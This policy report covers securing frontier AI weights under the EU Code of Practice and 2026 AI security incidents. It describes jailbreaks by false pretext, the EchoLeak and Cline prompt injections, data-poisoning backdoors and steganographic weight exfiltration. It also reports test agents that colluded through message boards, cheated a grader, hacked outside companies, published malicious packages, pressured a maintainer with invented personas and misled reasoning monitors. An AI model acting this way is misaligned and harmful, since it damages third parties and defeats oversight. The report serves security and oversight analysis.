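In 2024 RAND judged security level 5 to be out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for a data centre at that level. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with links that physically carry data in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the rules for communication between them. It covers facilities that run trained models, not those that train them. The SL5 Task Force is developing a standard for the same level. It works with more than 50 participants from AI companies, chip makers, government and elsewhere, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, Nevo, proposes a national effort to reach the level.

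Standards for the lower levels have also been slow to appear, and a European supervisor looking for agreed technical criteria in 2026 would have found mostly drafts and proposals. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres and recommended starting with current best practice. In July 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, published a draft analysis of threats and security gaps, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). The agenda for a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) included talks on a RAND standard for level 3 and on the task force's work.

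RAND has also extended its method to the techniques behind a model, such as a better way to train it. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts and identified 44 attack routes. The experts worried most about people, because an employee can't memorise a terabyte of weights but can reveal a training technique in conversation. Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen technique can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it.

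### What Commitment 6 requires

Under Commitment 6 of the Code of Practice, a provider first writes a Security Goal naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. Appendix 4 lists the measures for meeting the goal.

The glossary, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This definition matches RAND's description of a level 3 attacker almost word for word, with euros in place of dollars. The insiders include disgruntled employees, senior managers, industrial spies, and AI models that might copy themselves out.

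The provider must also plan for any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do now or will soon do. A company with one of the world's best models for cyberattacks could hardly leave out foreign intelligence services, but the Code doesn't explicitly require any provider to plan for attacks by a state. RAND's strongest attacker has about a thousand times the budget of the minimum attacker set by the Code.

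Suppose Alder, the fictional provider, has set its Security Goal. It now needs a register of every device and location that holds the weights, and an alert if anyone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security and keeps the keys in a chip built to protect them, so someone who steals a disk can't use the weights on it.

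Encryption doesn't protect the weights while the model runs, because they have to be decrypted first. Alder may decrypt them only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep them permanently. The Code also calls for confidential computing "as appropriate". This means that the processor works on the decrypted weights inside a protected area that other software on the machine can't read, and proves which program is running there. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next strategic step. But RAND considered it not yet ready for production in mid-2024 and placed it in level 4, so the Code goes beyond RAND's level 3 on this point.

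Alder must also run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or alter the weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, and confine its models so that they can't copy themselves out. It reviews at least every six months which people and programs have access, and limits how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface. RAND's experts disagree on what that number should be, and the Code lets Alder choose it.

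Finally, Alder has to check that its security measures work. It must hire or assign people to attack its defences, pay outsiders who find flaws in its public systems, test the integrity of its staff, and maintain a team that responds to alerts. It needs an independent security review only if its own expertise is inadequate, and Alder itself makes the first judgement about that. The Code is stricter about tests of a model's dangerous abilities, for which it generally requires outside testers. This difference is hard to justify, because a company that overestimates its own security team most needs a review.

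Alder may replace any specific measure in the first five parts of the appendix with another that achieves the same objective. It may also phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable. This flexibility suits companies with unusual systems, but the AI Office must then judge whether a substitute is as good as the original.

### The exemption for weaker models

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards can download the stronger one for free and has little reason to break into Alder's servers. RAND likewise saw no value in securing particular copies of a model once its weights are public. The exemption also spares providers an expense that would hardly reduce the risk of misuse.

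It is less clear how to compare two models. A model might be worse than an open model at almost everything but better at biology, and its theft could still add to the risk of a biological attack. The Code does not define "inferior", but it directs signatories to interpret its terms in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. On that reading, a model should be exempt only if a single open model is at least as capable in every area that matters for systemic risk.

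The exemption also makes one company's duties depend on another's choices. If a developer that has not signed the Code releases a powerful open model, even recklessly, every signatory with a weaker closed model becomes exempt from Commitment 6. Defenders of the exemption can fairly answer that protecting the weaker models would not undo the release.

That answer does not hold for sabotage, because Commitment 6 covers more than theft and the exemption removes all of it, including the duty to check training data for tampering. A backdoor planted in Alder's model would endanger Alder's customers however good the free alternatives are. An exemption limited to the measures that keep the weights secret would fit the reasoning better. The Code's exemption also has no counterpart in the AI Act's own cybersecurity duty, so a provider that relies on it may still have to show that its protection is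 adequate.

### Limiting outgoing data

Among the Code's suggestions for protecting the weights is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that use them. The effect is easy to calculate:

time to copy the model = size in bits ÷ bits per second

If Alder's model has one trillion parameters and stores each in 8 bits, the file is 8 × 10^12 bits, or one terabyte. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief needs 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours, to copy it. At 10 megabits per second, copying it takes 800,000 seconds, or 9.3 days. Alder's security team could easily miss an intruder for two hours, but has a much better chance of noticing one over nine days.

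The thief can shorten this time by compressing the file. A tenfold compression would reduce Alder's 9.3 days to about 22 hours, and a thief can often accept a loss of quality that Alder's customers might not. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this danger and still ranks strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences.

Bandwidth limits are practical because text takes little data to send. If each token takes about 32 bits, 10 megabits per second carries about 310,000 tokens, enough for about 6,000 customers who each receive 50 tokens a second. But a million such customers would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and a thief using all of that capacity could copy the whole model in under an hour and a half. Alder could divide the service among many sites, each with its own limit, but it would have to stop an intruder from moving between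 them.

RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic limits outgoing data. It also recommends that a server send a message only in reply to an incoming request. An intruder would then have to keep sending requests from outside, and the provider could check who was sending them.

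An intruder who has hacked a model's server could slowly smuggle out the weights in ordinary answers by making the model's random choices of tokens encode pieces of the file. To detect this, a second computer can repeat the calculation with the same random numbers and check whether it gets the same tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that, in tests on four models, alarms came quickly whenever the attacker did not know the random numbers. Some attackers who did know them went undetected for 250 answers, but they could send only a few hundredths of a bit per token.

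At 0.03 bits per token, leaking Alder's model would take about 2.7 × 10^14 tokens, or 27 years of output at 310,000 tokens a second. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, which fit easily into 250 answers. The check could therefore protect the weights from slow copying but still miss the theft of the key that unlocks a stolen encrypted copy.

### Distillation: copying through the front door

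A rival can get much of the benefit of a strong model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends the strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Most providers that sell access to their models forbid customers from using distillation to build competing products.

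In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign, involving 28 million responses according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026). In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

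The US government supported the companies. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said that these six companies had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as writing that such campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy".

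China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the next day and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. The ministry said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

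The ministry's point that distillation is legitimate does little to resolve the dispute, because Anthropic and the US agencies agree. They object to the alleged use of false accounts, concealment of where requests came from, and breach of the providers' terms. The accusers, who compete with the accused, hold the account records that could show whether these things happened. Reports from several separate observers do support the accusations. Just Security recounts that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, and that Google reported similar attempts against Gemini.

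The published figures are much weaker evidence for the agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions used in pre-training, although fine-tuning needs far less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's efficiency at least partly to algorithmic innovations and count distillation as one of them. To separate the contributions, someone would have to train the same model with and without the disputed answers.

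Most of the measures in Appendix 4 do nothing against distillation, because the weights never leave the server and a limit on outgoing data can't stop answers that customers are paying for. RAND's level 3 includes a cap on queries per account, but Anthropic's figures for the first three companies average only about 670 exchanges per account. A cap of 1,000 might have let most of those exchanges through. Providers therefore have to look for patterns across accounts and check who their customers are, which slows access for honest customers.

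Distillation also poses less systemic risk than theft, because a thief gets all of the model's abilities while a distiller gets only the answers the model will give. If Claude refuses to help with a weapon, for example, the copy learns nothing about weapons from the refusal. The danger grows if the distiller also has a working jailbreak, or wants abilities such as advanced programming that the provider sells openly and that are useful for attacks. The distiller then decides what safeguards, if any, the copy will have.

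### Tampering with training data

An attacker may prefer to alter a model before anyone uses it. RAND left this out of its study of theft, but Appendix 4 requires providers to check their training data for signs of tampering.

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published the best-known experiment on data poisoning in October 2025. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, and was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

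About 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. A hundred documents did not work reliably. For the largest model, 250 documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training data. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

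The experiment tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, in models much smaller than the best ones, and later training might weaken a backdoor. It therefore does not show that 250 documents could make a leading commercial model help with weapons. But the number is small enough to make the Code's check difficult. If 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 250 million, a reviewer who reads 10,000 chosen at random has only about a 1% chance of finding one. Providers therefore need automated searches for suspicious patterns, records of where their data came from, and tests of the finished model for hidden triggers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at AI companies also worry that poisoned data could teach a model to leak its developer's secrets when an outsider types the right words.

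## Incidents in deployed models and during testing

Prompt attacks have succeeded against deployed products as well as in laboratories. In 2026, models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, although no attacker had told them to.

### A hacking campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations (Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The company attributed the operation with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The hackers targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

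According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the hackers got past Claude's refusals by pretending to be a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. This jailbreak was difficult to train against because a real security firm would ask for much the same work and Claude cannot check who is asking. Claude then carried out 80–90% of the operation with little human involvement. The hackers got into some high-value targets, according to The AI Track's *Anthropic Reports Cyber-Espionage Campaign by Chinese State Group*. Anthropic then disrupted the campaign and improved its detection of this kind of misuse.

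The hackers stole no weights, so measures against model theft would not have stopped them. The attribution and the 80–90% figure come from Anthropic, which holds the logs. In February 2026, CyberScoop reported that no state group had used Google's Gemini to automate so much of an attack. Google analyst John Hultquist suggested that some spies may not want the extra speed and scale if automation makes them easier to detect.

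### EchoLeak: a stranger's email and an office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an organisation's emails and documents. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the victim clicking on anything. When Copilot retrieved the email along with the organisation's own material, it followed the instructions and put private data into a web request that the attacker could read.

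The EchoLeak attack evaded Microsoft's filter for prompt injections and a mechanism that removed suspicious links, according to *EchoLeak* (2025). Copilot could contact only approved web domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would pass Copilot's request on to the attacker.

Aim reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, and the details became public in June 2025. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the score in the US government's vulnerability database was 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

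*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier, similar attack on Copilot, which researchers reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. The victim of that attack had to click a link, so the later one was more dangerous. Researchers also found a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have had no record of it. The absence of known exploitation is therefore less reassuring for these flaws than for an attack that leaves traces on the victim's own network.

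### Cline: a bug report that led to a software release

In February 2026, a prompt attack on Cline, an open-source coding assistant, reached users. Cline's maintainers had set up an agent, powered by Claude, in December 2025 to sort the bug reports that anyone can post on its public project page. On 9 February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that an attacker could hijack the agent with text in a report's title and then get the credentials that Cline uses to publish its software. Eight days later, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, according to Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

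The altered version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that the users had not asked for. Cline's *Post-mortem* puts the release at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. By 11:23 a.m. Cline had published a clean version and revoked the stolen credential. AI Agent Knowledge Base's *Clinejection* estimates that about 4,000 developers' machines installed the package. Cline found no malicious code in the package, but whoever published it could have included some.

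The AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* entry says only that the intruder "reportedly" used prompt injection, because nobody has identified the intruder. If so, the injection was only the first step. The agent's workflow shared temporary storage with the process that released the software, and the stolen credential still worked more than a week after Khan's disclosure. Snyk notes that each of these weaknesses was already well understood. A model that resisted the injection would have stopped the attack, and so would ordinary separation between the agent that read strangers' text and the system that published software.

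### Break-ins during tests

Between July and September 2026, four companies and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that models had acted against outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had asked the models to attack practice targets, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. No published account attributes the incidents to a hostile prompt from an outsider.

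| Tester | How the models reached the internet | Effect on outsiders | How the incident came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They exploited an unknown flaw in a software service | Break-in at Hugging Face and theft of private data | Hugging Face detected the intruder; OpenAI later traced it to its own tests |
| Anthropic | A connection left open by mistake | Stolen credentials and data at several organisations | Anthropic searched old test records |
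| Meta | A connection left open by mistake | Break-in at one company | Meta confirmed it in August |
| Google | A test that was apparently misconfigured | Break-ins at three companies, reportedly with no data taken | Google confirmed a newspaper report in September |
| UK AISI | Testers allowed access on purpose | Attempts to deceive people and plant malicious code | A security alert on the institute's network |

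### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to training runs two months earlier. In May, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note in Artifactory, a service OpenAI's agents used to install software, asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that were supposed to work alone were exchanging messages through Artifactory. By 26 May, some agents had also used it to reach the internet.

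OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. One of its teams saw some of this activity in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its cyber tests three days later, before the leaders of the response understood the activity.

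The agents were back online the next day. Their test, ExploitGym, requires a model to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Some agents reasoned that Hugging Face might host the solutions. Between 10 and 13 July they used login details exposed online and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of its servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

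Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read online that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about its own network on 19 July and connected the two events a day later. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role, on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August report is less flattering because it includes the missed signals from May and June.

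OpenAI stopped the test and initially cut off all outgoing traffic from its research machines. It locked away the weights of the main model involved, which it had never meant to release. It is also using much more computing power to monitor models' written reasoning.

Messages between the agents had some of the same effect as a prompt injection. When one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems without permission, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. Training a model to resist untrusted text may therefore also help when the text comes from another copy of the model.

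### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic checked its own tests in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers 141,006 test runs and reports three incidents. The company found a fourth in August. All four happened in tests built by a contractor, Irregular. The prompts falsely described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access.

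In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into that company's systems and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software is installed from. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose login details Claude then used to get further into its systems. In a third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic managed to contact two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

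Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that everything was simulated. In September, it said that it should not have relied so much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and added clues that the systems were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning as well as the faulty set-up.

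In a simulated version of the PyPI test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. These rates are hard to apply to real situations because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the PyPI incident. One type would have missed it, because Mythos 5's repeated statements that nothing was real misled the monitor too. METR, an independent evaluator, is to investigate all four incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff and records.

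### Meta, Google and the UK institute

Irregular also ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models escaped the test environment. In a statement to CNN quoted by Willison (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. The Google incidents happened in May. Gemini used public information and guessed login details to get into three companies' systems, according to The National's *Google says Gemini model hacked three companies during test* (2026). Google confirmed the incidents in September after a Wall Street Journal report, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). Because Irregular was involved at Anthropic, Meta and Google, the incidents at the three companies are not independent evidence of how often companies misconfigure their tests.

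The British case was different because the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The model also attempted prompt injection itself, by planting hidden instructions for other AI systems to find.

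The institute's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only an alert human had prevented harm. Some of the prompts contained an error that made the agents think the task had no permitted solution. That error cannot fully explain the agents' behaviour, because they also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

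### Why the remedies differ

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that companies will choose the wrong remedies if they treat the test incidents as a single problem. A filter for hostile prompts, for example, would have done little to prevent any of them. Anthropic, Meta and Google needed someone to check that the test machines were offline. OpenAI had tried to isolate its machines, so it needed stronger barriers around the shared service and a faster response to alerts. UK AISI is limiting which parts of the internet its agents can reach and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

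Better training is a remedy for both test incidents and prompt attacks. Anthropic accepts that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, but argues that Claude should behave well even when other protections fail. Anthropic also says the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents.

However, testers cannot simply leave those safeguards on, because the EU's Code of Practice expects them to bring out a model's full abilities. The more of these abilities they bring out, the more dangerous the model is and the more its containment matters. In August 2026, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) in the US published a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations.

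### What incident records leave out

A single incident can show that a failure is possible, and a detailed report can explain how it happened. OpenAI's report shows that agents in separate test runs can work together to attack another company, a possibility that a provider might have ruled out before July 2026. It also identifies the steps at which someone could have intervened.

Incident reports are a much poorer guide to how often such failures happen. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In UK AISI's test, agents took unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. The two rates come from different tasks and conditions, so neither is a general rate of misbehaviour. UK AISI's ten runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The institute says it cannot yet tell how likely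 the behaviour is elsewhere.

Even the number of attempted prompt attacks is usually unreported, because failed attacks seldom make the news. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) is a rare exception. It describes a public challenge to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate would be below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. But the assistant had instructions not to reply to emails, and after about 500 of them it noted that it was probably in a security exercise. The result is encouraging for that assistant, but it doesn't mean that an expert attacking a different one would fail.

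An incident becomes public only if someone notices it and decides to publish it. Companies that search harder therefore tend to look worse than companies that never look and so have nothing to disclose. Anthropic missed its fourth incident at first and then searched about 481 million records for others. Google's incidents stayed out of the public record for about four months, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says in its headline that Google "kept it quiet". The Code of Practice's deadlines apply to reports to the AI Office, so they would not necessarily have made the incidents public sooner.

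Providers also choose which cases of misuse to describe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies from December 2025 to August 2026, in all of which Anthropic disrupted the activity. Such a report cannot include misuse that the provider failed to detect. Misuse of open-weight models is likely to be under-represented too, because no provider sees the prompts.

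Incident databases repeat these gaps and can add errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor with AI-generated summaries of news reports. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that Meta's model did no damage. A second entry on the same event, OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), mentions "system modifications". A third, OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), attributes both this event and OpenAI's incident to Irregular's misconfigured environment. OpenAI's account and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contradict that explanation of OpenAI's incident. Anyone who counted each entry as a separate incident would get the total wrong, and anyone who relied on the third would get one of the causes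 wrong.

### Real attackers and laboratory methods

Real attackers often use simpler methods than researchers do. In June 2026, hijackers took over Instagram and Facebook accounts through Meta's support chatbot. According to Global News, the chatbot sent a verification code to a new email address controlled by the hijacker, then offered to reset the password. Helping people recover accounts was one of the chatbot's functions, so the hijackers did not need to disguise a forbidden request. Meta has fixed the problem. In August, *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a case in which the attacker needed little skill.

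False identities are common in both settings. According to Techzine, Google has found attackers telling models to act as security researchers or firmware experts. This resembles the role-play that got past early versions of ChatGPT and the pretext used in the 2025 hacking campaign. Some attackers focus on automation instead. In a case from September 2026, a suspected criminal who had broken into a company's cloud systems combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions into a team of agents. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

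EchoLeak is much closer to the laboratory work. Its designers, who were professional researchers, studied each of Copilot's defences and found a way round it, as the adaptive attackers did in the study by Nasr and colleagues. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that some criminals are also developing their own tools for attacking AI agents through indirect prompt injection.

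None of these attackers is known to have used many-shot jailbreaking or automated searches through thousands of prompts. This is only weak evidence that such methods are unimportant in practice, because attackers have no reason to use them while a plausible lie still works. Attackers may turn to harder methods as providers block the simple ones. For now, a provider that tests only sophisticated attacks could miss the ones its customers are most likely to face.

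Laboratory success rates also leave out much of what determined the harm in these cases, because an experiment usually ends when the model gives a forbidden answer or takes a forbidden action. At Cline, the damage depended on what the hijacked agent's workflow was connected to and how quickly staff revoked a credential, and a provider could halve its model's attack success rate without changing either.

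## What providers disclose and what the EU has enforced

Most public evidence about whether providers comply comes from the providers themselves. The AI Office receives fuller documents, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand further documents, test models and impose fines.

### Published frameworks and system cards

Large providers publish safety frameworks, which set out a standing policy on dangerous abilities, and system cards, which each describe one model and its tests. These contain much of the same information as the Framework and Model Report that the AI Office receives under the Code of Practice, but companies have more control over what the published documents include.

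Companies measure the same danger in different ways. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memo from Apollo Research, collects the tests that three companies had set for models that can do AI research themselves. OpenAI evaluates whether a model can accelerate AI research, including work on its own abilities. Under Anthropic's policy, the test is whether a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind has one threshold for a substantial acceleration of AI progress and another for a model that could do the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher might not be able to replace a whole team, so two system cards that both report "below the threshold" may describe models with quite different abilities.

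A system card is more informative when the company explains how close the model came to a threshold. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model could not do the junior researcher's job, but that models with "highly effective scaffolding" (the software and tools around a model) might not be far from the threshold. A regulator who reads that knows to ask how much scaffolding the testers used.

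The published figures on jailbreaks are harder to use. OpenAI's refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra show a large improvement against one set of attacks, but they don't measure how long an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak. An outside test like UK AISI's measures that much better, provided the card identifies the version tested.

Providers have a good reason to publish less about security, since a detailed account of the defences around the weights would help a thief. That reason does not apply to stating what the defences are meant to stop. A company could say it aims to stop a criminal group but not a foreign intelligence service, and outsiders could then judge whether that was enough for the model.

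### Independent reviews of the documents

Reviewers who compare companies also rely on what those companies disclose. Stelling and colleagues used companies' public commitments and descriptions of their practices, and the review that CSET cited counted the companies that reported substantive testing.

A poor result in a review of this kind can mean either that the company did not run the test or that it ran the test without disclosing it. Companies can fairly object that such reviews reward good writing. But a provider can usually disclose that it ran a test, and outline the result, without helping an attacker, so failing to do so does count against it.

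A good result is also limited evidence, because a company can describe a sound procedure and then fail to follow it. OpenAI had alerts and on-call staff in June 2026, and the staff advised that the test could continue.

### What the Commission can do

For the first year of the duties, the Commission could not enforce them against providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach in that period as very cooperative. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) writes that the office spent the year supporting companies, collecting information and holding "technical compliance dialogues". Since August 2026 it has had four main powers, which the German site KIberblick sets out in an article by Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*:

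| Article of the AI Act | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have others evaluate it, and require access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum fine is €15 million for providers with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. For a small company, €15 million can be far more than 3% of turnover. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

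The Commission can also fine a provider for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model. This power matters when the main evidence is the provider's own account. If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company then risks a fine for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Before ordering a company to act under Article 93, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission may make binding.

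Restriction, withdrawal and recall keep a model off the EU market, so none of them would have prevented the break-ins of 2026, which happened during the companies' own tests. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools but says a provider can respond that it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Pandit wants regulators to clarify which mitigations they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider has solved the problem. For the test incidents, such an order would be much more useful than a recall.

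### From the first requests to the planned investigations

On 31 July, two days before the new powers took effect, Commission officials were already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

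The Commission sent requests to some of the most advanced developers but not all, because it had been in close contact with certain providers for months. The list of recipients is therefore a poor guide to which companies it suspects. Cornelißen cites a report that the August requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact.

Two disclosures in September raised doubts about how well incident reporting was working. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. The date matters because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had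 to be precise about the planned measures.

On 11 September, researchers published an account of a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not reported the attack, which the Act required, according to Soares. This is the clearest apparent breach of the incident-reporting duty on the public record. It also shows how much the duty depends on the provider, since OpenAI did notify the AI Office about Hugging Face. Also on 11 September, Regnier said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

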